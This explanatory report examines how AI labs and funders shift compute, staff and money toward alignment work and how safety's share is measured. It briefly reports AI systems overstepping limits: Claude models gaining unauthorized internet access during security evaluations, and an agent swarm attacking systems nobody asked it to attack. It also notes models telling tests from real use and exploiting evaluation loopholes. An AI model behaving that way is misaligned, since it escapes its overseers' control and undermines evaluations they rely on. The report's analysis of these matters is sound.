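# Shifting resources from non-critical projects to AI alignment: incentives and governance in AI labs and funders

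## What it means to shift resources to alignment

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Ortutay (2026) described it in the Associated Press article *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* as making the systems behave in line with human values and intent. Some of this work happens at universities and nonprofits that depend on grants. Much of the rest happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, where it competes with the company's other work for chips, engineers and money. Many researchers, and lately some lab executives, think more of all three should move from less important work to alignment.

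AI systems need alignment because of how developers train them. Developers reward a model for output that scores well on some measure, but *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that the measure usually fails to capture everything the developers wanted. A system can then learn to meet the literal terms of a task without achieving its purpose. Training data also never covers every situation, so a system may pursue the wrong goal in situations it didn't encounter during training.

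In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Fixing the configuration closes one route to the internet but doesn't change a model's readiness to use another.

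Anthropic's team page, *Alignment*, describes the kind of work alignment researchers do. Some develop methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. Others test whether the models stay that way in a broad range of circumstances, and build safeguards around them. This testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Safety research is broader and includes alignment, monitoring, safeguards against misuse and risk testing. Companies often publish a figure only for safety research as a whole, which makes it hard to say how much goes to alignment.

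### The resources

Compute means the chips, and time on them, that a lab uses to train, test and run models. Skilled staff are the researchers and engineers who can do the work. Money pays for both, though with a lag. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that one frontier lab buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, made well before the chips go into use. Over a few months, then, a lab is mostly dividing up compute it has already arranged to have, so giving more to alignment means giving less to something else. Over a few years, it can buy more. Staff can change teams faster than a company can build a data center, but they are less interchangeable than chips. An engineer who is very good at speeding up training runs may not be good at working out why a model deceives its users.

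The main resource of funders such as governments and philanthropic foundations is mostly money. They can pay for alignment research outside the labs, but they usually have no say over how a lab divides its chips among its teams.

People who want a shift often say the resources should come from non-critical projects. A project is non-critical if whoever sets the budget judges that the organization can cut or delay it. That judgment depends on the goal, and no outside standard settles it. A new consumer product may look dispensable to an alignment researcher and essential to the executive who has to meet next year's revenue target.

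### Three uses of compute

Gan sorts a lab's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work (running a trained model is called inference). Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. If x is the fraction of compute in capability research, s the fraction in safety research and i the fraction serving customers, then

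x + s + i = 1

and every point added to s has to come out of x or i. A chip that spends the night testing whether a model lies is not answering customers' questions that night, and it is not training the next model either.

The effect of moving a chip to alignment depends on whether it was serving customers or running capability research. If it was serving customers, they get less service now and the lab has less to sell, but the next model arrives on schedule. If it was running capability research, customers keep today's service but wait longer for a better model.

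Compute is harder to divide in practice than in the equation. Gan quotes Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its public share offering, where the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. That supports the idea that one use directly displaces another. But Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, so chips set up for one job may not move to another without loss.

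The categories also overlap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and notes that some safety work uses compute while a model is running, for instance to monitor it better. A monitor that reads a customer's session is both a safety measure and part of serving that customer, so someone has to decide which category to count it under.

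### Four acts that go by the same name

When a lab announces that it is putting more into safety, it may be doing any of several things. An invented lab shows the difference. It starts with 1,000 chips, divided in the proportions Gan assumes for a lab at full speed: 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. (Anthropic's published figure of about 6 percent is a share of research compute alone.)

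| What the lab does | Total chips | Customers | Capability research | Safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 450 | 500 | 50 | 5% |
| Doubles in size, keeps the same shares | 2,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Doubles in size, raises the safety share | 2,000 | 900 | 900 | 200 | 10% |
| Stays the same size, moves 50 chips out of capability research | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 100 | 10% |
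| Stays the same size, postpones a training run | 1,000 | 450 | 500 | 50 | 5% |

A lab that keeps safety's share of its compute constant as it grows can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety compute, even though nobody chose to favor safety. When safety research goes from 50 chips to 100, capability research's lead over it grows from 450 chips to 900. In Gan's scenario a lab's compute doubles every six months, so this takes only half a year. The lab could even cut safety's share from 5 percent to 4 percent over the same period and still report 60 percent more safety compute, because safety research would have 80 chips instead of 50.

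Raising alignment's share during growth still involves a choice, since capability research grows to 900 chips when it could have grown to 1,000. But that is still 80 percent more than it had before, and no team has to give up anything it is using.

Moving chips within a fixed total is reallocation in the strict sense. The lab ends up with the same 100 safety chips that growth alone would have given it, but it has them now because a capability team gave up 50 it was using. Similarly, transferring ten engineers from model training to alignment enlarges the alignment team just as hiring ten new researchers would, but it also shrinks the model training team.

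Postponing a training run does not by itself give safety research more chips, so the bottom row of the table is identical to the top one. Unless someone reassigns the chips, the capability teams can use them for smaller experiments or they can stand idle. The delay may still give safety research more time. Ortutay reported that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) modeled such a delay with other research and development continuing, and estimated that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model understates the delay a little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company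 might simply be spending the time and compute on later stages of training, as part of its normal cycle. Announcing a delay does not settle that question, because it does not show how the chips were used instead.

Anthropic also seems to have moved people. According to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), the technology site TechCrunch reported that more than 100 technical staff had shifted to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If so, the company delayed pre-training and reassigned staff in the same week, but only the staff transfer fits the strict definition.

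Policy writers sometimes refer to both as "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research group, proposed in August 2026 that pacing should mean moving compute and talent away from the riskiest automated AI research once it crosses a danger threshold. The freed resources could go to research on safety and society's resilience, but they could also go to serving customers and building new applications. A lab could therefore pace itself in this sense without moving any resources to alignment.

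### The call for one third

The best-known demand for a fixed proportion comes from Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors. In a paper published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, they call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. TIME reported the first version in October 2023, when 24 AI experts released it. A few months earlier, OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to aligning future superhuman systems.

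The wording leaves a good deal open. The fraction applies to research and development, so customer service falls outside it. In the invented lab, taking chips as a stand-in for money, research and development uses 550 chips, and the 50 in safety research are 9 percent of those, not 5 percent. One third would be about 183. If the other 133 all came from capability research, safety would rise to about 18 percent of the lab's total compute, and capability research would still have twice as much. (Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to the funding for capabilities, which is true only in a loose sense.)

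The money would also cover far more than alignment. The list of research problems includes oversight, robustness to new situations and understanding the inner workings of models, but also reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against misuse. A company could meet the target while doing little alignment research. Bengio and colleagues justify the size of the fraction by the stakes and don't calculate what the extra money would buy. Their estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety supports spending more, but not a third specifically. Proposals from 2026 are more specific. AI Futures Project, for example, suggests that the US government set one minimum share of compute for outside customers and another for safety research whose results companies must publish.

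### The case for shifting, and the case against

One argument for a shift is that a lab collects the revenue from a more capable model, while people who never chose to take part would share the damage if the model caused a disaster. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut corners on safety for a competitive edge, "leaving society to deal with the consequences." If that is right, a lab that weighs only its own gains and losses will spend too little on alignment, even if it is well run and its managers mean well. Competition makes this worse because, as IFP notes, pressure to stay at the frontier can pull companies away from investing in monitoring and control of their models, especially as rivals automate more of their research.

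The other main argument is that time is short. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. On this view, alignment work is most valuable before more capable models arrive. Bengio and colleagues also argue that training bigger models with more compute will not by itself solve the problem, so a lab cannot count on capability research to solve it along the way.

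Even people who favor slowing down disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

One objection to shifting resources is that alignment may lack good uses for them. In 2023, Amodei found the idea of slowing down unpersuasive because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak to deceive or scheme in any serious way, and he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks the objection no longer applies, because current models show plenty of misbehavior to study.

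Extra chips may still help less and less, which is a weaker form of the objection. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute it gets. Doubling safety compute then speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan did not measure these effects, but similar diminishing returns are plausible in a field that may be short of ideas as well as chips. Bengio and colleagues concede that some of the problems may need breakthroughs, and that they do not know whether technical work can solve them in time.

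Opponents of a large shift can also argue that commercial work pays for research. Revenue from customers helps buy next year's chips, including those that safety teams will use, so a lab that underfunds its products may have less to allocate later. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a safety-minded company can move its rivals toward better practices, and that it has more influence if it leads the market. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A lab that accepts his reasoning has grounds for treating much of its customer and capability work as part of its safety mission, and will therefore be willing to call fewer projects non-critical.

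## How AI companies decide which projects are critical

Researchers at frontier labs usually have to request chips for large experiments. An alignment team might, for example, want $2 million of compute to test whether a new model conceals its aims from its users. If executives give the chips to someone else, the experiment may not happen, even though nobody at the lab called it non-critical.

### How a request travels through a lab

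The most detailed public account of this procedure is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which drew on half a dozen unnamed sources. They said that OpenAI divided its compute through a regular budget and reassessed it every quarter. Researchers with new projects between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond what the budget gave them. Senior executives decided these requests. The sources said that the company routinely turned down Superalignment, the team it had set up to work out how to control future superhuman systems. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals to the team, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

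Under such a system, an alignment team that thinks of an experiment three weeks into a thirteen-week quarter can wait ten weeks for the next budget or ask for an exception, and teams with a powerful sponsor get exceptions more easily. Kahn's sources said the departure of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, left Superalignment without the only member who had enough political capital to argue for its compute. One of them said the team had struggled to get chips from the start, so even having a sponsor may not have been enough.

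OpenAI seems to have kept the basic arrangement. Criddle (2026), in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, reported for the Financial Times that researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", as they do at other large technology companies. Several people close to OpenAI told her that researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused or given too little compute to validate their ideas. Getting too little may be worse than being refused, because a team can spend weeks on an experiment too small to settle its question and then have nothing to show at the next budget meeting.

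Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described a more conversational process on an investment podcast in May 2026. The episode's summary, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), mentions daily meetings to divide compute between model development, internal use and customers. In a transcript of the interview, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao explains that each team says what it would do with the chips and the group then discusses the return on investment. Anthropic can change the allocation fairly quickly afterwards, but it always keeps a minimum level of compute for model development, even if that makes customers harder to serve.

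Internal use mostly means Anthropic's staff running its own models to speed up their work. Rao says the company could bring in billions of dollars by selling that compute to customers, but keeps it because it takes a long-term view. So Anthropic already gives up large sales for later benefits, but Rao's three categories don't include safety research, and he mentions no minimum amount of compute for it. An alignment team presumably draws on model development or internal use, where it competes with teams whose returns are easier to estimate. Engineers who find a way to run a model on fewer chips free up compute for other teams, while researchers who find that a model conceals its aims may give the company a reason to postpone a product.

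The people behind these two accounts had reasons to slant them in opposite directions. Kahn's sources knew a team that had lost its argument with management, while Rao helps run the process he described and was speaking partly to investors. The discussions he calls collaborative and not zero-sum are zero-sum when the total is fixed, even if people conduct them politely.

Anthropic describes its compute as one fungible pool in the registration statement for its share offering, which Gan quotes. Pooling broadens the competition for compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that makes it possible, a layer that Anthropic spent years building to assign jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud providers. Pooling helps the alignment team because chips that served customers yesterday can run its experiment today,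 but it also means that the team can rarely argue that its chips would otherwise sit idle.

Forlini's figures give a rough idea of how much revenue Anthropic gives up to run the experiment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that ratio, the compute for the $2 million experiment corresponds to about $4 million of sales. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The chips that serve customers must earn more than the average, since the compute bill also covers research that hasn't earned anything yet, but the next customer in line may pay less than the typical one. Still, Anthropic told investors that it is focused on improving the ratio, and an experiment without a customer worsens it in the quarter when it runs.

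### OpenAI's turn towards ChatGPT

In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude had become much better at writing code. According to the news site American Bazaar, Altman told staff that ChatGPT had to become dramatically faster, more personal and more reliable. He shelved work on advertising, AI shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse.

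Two of those three projects were fairly direct ways to make money, so Altman can't have ranked projects by near-term revenue alone. He was defending a product with about 800 million users against Gemini, which grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million, according to American Bazaar. A company that keeps its users can sell them advertising later. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, similarly told Criddle that the company's real advantage lay in its users and no longer in having the best model.

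Ten current and former employees told Criddle that OpenAI had also moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. The teams that built Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected because the company considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said that over the previous year OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models.

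Jerry Tworek's case is the most telling because he was senior and his project was long-term research. He was a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning and spent seven years at the company. He wanted to study continuous learning, a model's ability to learn from new data over time without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek left in January 2026, saying he wanted to explore kinds of research that were hard to do at OpenAI.

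Pachocki had scientific reasons for refusing. According to people familiar with the dispute, he disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. That makes it hard to tell how much commercial pressure influenced his decision. Better language models also improve ChatGPT, so an executive who favors them on scientific grounds doesn't have to choose between the research and the product. Backing Tworek's idea, by contrast, would have meant going against the company's immediate interest.

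Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company is turning away from research. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers start themselves and that extend beyond any single product, but he gave no figures. His statement and the employees' complaints can both be true. Research on language models can be foundational and still help ChatGPT, so most of OpenAI's compute could remain in research while research outside language models shrinks. Chen also said the research is heading towards an automated researcher, and projects that contribute to that goal start with an advantage. A former senior employee said other projects were welcome in theory, but that getting resources for them was so hard that working on one felt like being "a second-class citizen to the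 main bets."

None of these disputes was mainly about alignment, though Andrea Vallone's came closest. She led OpenAI's research on model policy and left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit said the company had given her an "impossible" mission, protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The episode as a whole shows that a lab's leaders can move chips and staff within months, and that they will accept losing senior people to do it. A chief executive who declared a code red over alignment could use the same procedure.

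### What makes a project critical

Revenue is the most familiar test. It matters especially at a company with large fixed bills, such as Anthropic. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments for future compute and infrastructure at between $542 billion and $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so even the lowest of these figures equals about eight years of revenue at that rate. Some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years, and Anthropic expects to grow, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time and Anthropic would still have to pay.

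Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion raised. Even with that much cash, managers who have signed contracts on this scale have good reason to prioritize whatever keeps customers and to ask the alignment team to wait a quarter. Some alignment work also brings in revenue. A business won't let an AI agent handle its accounts if the agent sometimes invents entries to finish the job, so training that makes the model more dependable also helps to sell it. But choosing projects by revenue favors work on faults that customers notice over work on those they don't, such as a model successfully concealing its aims.

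AI companies can also judge projects by how much they help the company in the race with its rivals, and this test can favor projects with no customers. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If so, compute for automating AI research is about as critical as anything at the company. But people who worry about the race would cut this research first, and IFP's pacing proposal would take compute away from the riskiest part of it.

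A lab's revenue depends partly on its position in the race. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew by 45 percent over three months, which counted as disappointing. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models had fallen behind rivals in practical quality, though he says seasonally weak demand could also explain it. If he is right about model quality, a lab that falls a little behind loses sales within a quarter or two. Rao defends Anthropic's minimum for model development on similar grounds, because he thinks the returns to having the most capable models are extremely high, especially among business customers. An executive who believes this will see a pause in capability research as a threat to revenue, even if customers keep all the compute they have today.

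Anthropic's stated purpose is unlikely to settle a dispute over chips between its alignment team and the team training its next model, because both can cite it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it has to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's lasting benefit. The alignment team can appeal to the word "responsible", while the team training the next model can appeal to "development" and add Amodei's argument that a safety-minded company has more influence if it leads the market.

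Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the registration statement, because it wants to sound like a normal company. He also concluded in late October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it delayed a training run on its own, although only by weeks. So the registration statement is an imperfect guide to what Anthropic will do. It may still matter inside the company, because investors will have had little reason to expect any expensive safety project that a manager later proposes.

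### When safety work becomes a condition of release

When a company judges projects by revenue, position in the race or mission, its alignment team depends on goodwill for resources. A safety framework, which is a written company policy linking measured dangers to required precautions, can change that. The company names a dangerous ability, decides how to test for it, and commits to certain safeguards before it releases a model with that ability or, in some cases, develops the model further.

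Suppose a framework forbids a company from releasing a model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, unless the company has filters that reliably block such help. While the model is in training, the team that builds the filters competes with many others for compute. Then tests show that the model has crossed the threshold. If the company expects the model to bring in $100 million a week, and refusing the filter team $2 million of compute would delay the release by a week, the refusal costs fifty times what it saves. The finance chief who rejected the team's request before the tests will now approve it to avoid losing revenue, without being any more concerned about biological weapons.

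In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy effectively made work on protections part of launching a product. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the policy's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model under stricter protections, including classifiers that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

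Such a trigger helps only the work that the framework lists. Filters and security are easy to list because a company can specify fairly exactly what it must have in place. The alignment team's experiment benefits only if the framework requires evidence about concealed aims before release, and it is harder to specify what evidence would be enough. The trigger also doesn't put pressure on executives until a model is nearly finished. That is early enough for a team that can build a filter in two months, but a team whose research takes three years would have needed its chips long before there was a model to test.

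The company usually sets the danger threshold, runs the evaluation and interprets doubtful results itself, and it makes more money if the model falls below the threshold. It can also change the rules. OpenAI's 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company can therefore override the threshold in response to competition, which is when executives feel the most pressure to do so. A threshold is still worth having because an executive who wants to overrule it must do so knowingly, but how much it protects safety work depends on how hard it is to amend.

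Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out safety goals with dates, which the company may revise. These goals don't depend on a model failing a test, so they can support work that has to start early. In a budget meeting, the alignment team can argue that the company has publicly promised a result by a certain month and will miss it without more compute, which is a better argument than most research teams have.

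A roadmap goal is weaker than a condition of release, however. Late filters would delay the product in the earlier example, but if a roadmap goal is late, Anthropic can move the date and ship the product anyway. Executives will often find it easier to disappoint the people who wrote the roadmap than to disappoint customers. Some room to revise is sensible, because researchers can't schedule discoveries and a goal that looked important in January may be pointless by October. But a company can give the same reasons when it has simply spent the compute on something else. Outsiders can tell whether that has happened only if Anthropic explains each change and says what resources the goal had received.

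### The same choice inside safety research

Even if a lab gave its safety teams everything they asked for, it would still have to decide which of their projects mattered most. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the computations inside AI models, announced new priorities. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that the team is shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months.

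The team had found it very difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms. It was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

Under the new priorities, a project to detect whether a model is concealing its aims has a good chance of support, while a project to map every mechanism in a single model has a poor chance, although a few years ago it might have looked like the purpose of the field. Whether these priorities are wise depends largely on how much time there is. A complete theory of neural networks in 2031 will come too late to help if danger is as close as Amodei fears. But if Lifland is right that the problem needs many years, somebody has to be doing the slow work now, and the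 unreliability of today's monitors may be a sign that they need the deeper understanding the team has put aside.

The decision resembles Pachocki's in that both favored work that was already producing results over more ambitious work that might not. The interpretability researchers made their own choice, whereas Tworek's was made for him, and they were aiming at safety, not at a better chatbot. But a lab that prefers results within 18 months will tend to disfavor basic research in any area. Universities and nonprofits could take on some of the work Anthropic's team is leaving, with longer deadlines but far fewer chips.

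## How much goes to alignment work and how it is counted

Anthropic has published an estimate of how much compute its safety work uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent. The two figures may overlap, because AI agents can also run safety experiments.

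Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The company also plans to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of its own risk teams. They would monitor figures such as the 6 percent, which for now is Anthropic's own estimate.

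### What the 6 percent covers

The percentage depends on what counts as safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of pacing, follows Amodei in counting alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation as safety. Even with a list like that, someone at the lab has to label each job on its chips by purpose. The easy method is to label jobs by team, counting everything the alignment team runs as safety work. This would miss any honesty tests that the team training the next model may run.

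A single week is also a short sample for a company whose workload changes as models move from training to release. Suppose safety uses 60 of a lab's 1,000 units of research compute. When a training run ends, the lab moves 250 of the other units to serving customers. Safety's share of research compute rises to 8 percent, although the safety teams' work hasn't changed. Heavy testing before a launch would also raise the share, but because the teams were doing more work. So the July figure can't show whether 6 percent is typical of Anthropic, or whether the share is growing.

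Safety's share of compute probably understates its share of effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, if a lab had 30 safety researchers and 70 capability researchers, and each capability researcher used seven times as much compute as each safety researcher, safety would have 30 percent of the researchers but just under 6 percent of the compute.

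This affects any comparison with the one third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues ask for. If the imaginary lab spent 80 percent of its research budget on compute and 20 percent on researchers, safety would get about 11 percent of the budget. That is nearly double safety's share of compute but only a third of the target.

### From research compute to all compute

The 6 percent leaves out the chips that serve customers. To get safety's share of everything, multiply it by the share of all compute that goes to research:

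safety's share of all compute = safety's share of research compute × research's share of all compute

The share of Anthropic's compute that goes to research is uncertain. Gan infers from the company's registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent and 73 percent respectively, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan also cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, which estimated that research and development made up about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's.

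In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rough average of $770 million a week. That quarter includes the week of the estimate.

| Research share assumed | Basis for the assumption | Safety's share of all compute | Safety compute in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
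| 50% | Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, applied to Anthropic | 3.0% | $23 million |
| 60% | Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 | 3.6% | $28 million |
| 73% | Everything except paying customers, first half of 2026 | 4.4% | $34 million |

Our best guess is that safety got between 3 and 4.5 percent of Anthropic's compute, somewhat less than the 5 percent Gan assumes for a lab at full speed. On the middle row, a week of safety compute would pay for fourteen of the $2 million experiments that the alignment team in the earlier example wanted to run. A year of it would be about $1.4 billion, more than three times the $433 million Anthropic spent on all compute in 2023. People can therefore make the same allocation look small by quoting the percentage or large by quoting the dollars.

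Some mismatches between the inputs could matter. The research shares describe 2025 or the first half of 2026, while the 6 percent describes a week in July. Anthropic changed a great deal in between. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that total for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. The research shares also measure spending, and a team's share of spending can differ from its share of computing power because an hour on an old chip costs less than an hour on a new one.

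The 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so it probably overstates research's share. But it is a minimum for everything outside paying customers, so the true research share could conceivably be higher. Spending was rising, so the week in July probably cost less than the quarter's average week. Even if research used all of the chips, safety would get no more than 6 percent of all compute.

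### Other companies, and counting people

The choice of denominator affects how safety's share appears to change over time. Epoch AI estimates that research and development fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. If a lab with the same split had given safety a steady 6 percent of research compute, safety's share of all compute would have dropped from 4.5 to 3 percent. But You finds that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year, and at that rate the lab's safety spending would have doubled. The lab could truthfully report that safety's share had held steady, that it had fallen by a third, or that its budget had doubled. Epoch AI's estimates include some safety work within research but don't separate it, so OpenAI's actual safety share can't be calculated from them.

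Google and Meta pose a more basic problem, because their AI labs are only part of each company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, counting only the AI labs at Google and Meta. If Google DeepMind published a safety percentage, readers would need to know whether it was a share of the lab's compute or of Google's as a whole.

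The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts evaluate companies' safety efforts, partly from a survey the companies fill in. *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) is the survey for Anthropic, with 34 questions that are mostly multiple choice. Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but they suit questions about policies better than questions about amounts, because two companies can tick the same box even if one spends ten times as much as the other.

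Headcount looks simpler than compute and is a better measure for some safety work, but it has the same problem of definition. In November, Anthropic reportedly moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, a broader set of areas than *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists. Dividing that number by Anthropic's total staff would therefore give a percentage that isn't comparable to the 6 percent.

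Headcount also measures less of the work each month. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic made the estimate by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and other internal documents and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Anthropic could sort the same tasks by whether they served safety or capability, which would give a third measure of safety's share. It would cover work by both people and AI, and a few very large training runs would affect it less than they affect compute.

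### Work that fits more than one category

All of these measures assume that someone can tell safety work from other work. Often they can, as when a lab tests whether a model hides its aims (safety research) or tries to train the next model on fewer chips (capability research). But much of what labs do is harder to classify because of capability spillover, where work done for safety also makes models more capable.

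Training a model to follow instructions is the standard example of work whose chips a lab could reasonably count as safety research, capability research, or product development. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback. People compared the model's answers, and OpenAI trained it to give the kind they preferred. This is alignment in a plain sense, since the model comes closer to doing what its users intend, but it also made the model far more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion, more than 100 times as many.

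Interpretability's spillover into capability work is less obvious. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text may reveal that the model is planning to deceive someone. It may equally reveal why the model keeps failing at some programming task, which engineers could then fix. The same tool and chips would then be used for both safety and capability work.

It is unclear whether monitoring AI agents counts as research. In August 2026 Anthropic's real-time system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 20,000 actions. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to human reviewers. These checks reduce risk, but most of them produce no new knowledge about alignment. If a lab counted them as safety research, its safety total would rise whenever its engineers gave more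 work to agents, even if that work was building a stronger model.

Security protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. It belongs in a broad definition of safety because it keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile governments. But it also protects the company's most valuable commercial asset, so a lab that cared only about profit would still pay for it. Because security does not change the model's goals, anyone interested in alignment specifically should want it reported separately.

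### Raising the share by relabelling

Because so much work is ambiguous, a lab can raise its reported share without reassigning any chips. In the invented lab from earlier, safety gets 50 of the 550 research chips, or 9 percent. Suppose 60 of the capability chips are used to train models to follow instructions, 250 are used for the next model's main training run, and 30 of the customer chips are used to monitor customers' sessions.

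| What the lab changes in its accounts | Safety chips | Research chips | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 550 | 9% |
| Counts instruction training as alignment | 110 | 550 | 20% |
| Counts monitoring as safety research | 80 | 580 | 14% |
| Counts the main training run as production, not research | 50 | 300 | 17% |
| Makes all three changes | 140 | 330 | 42% |

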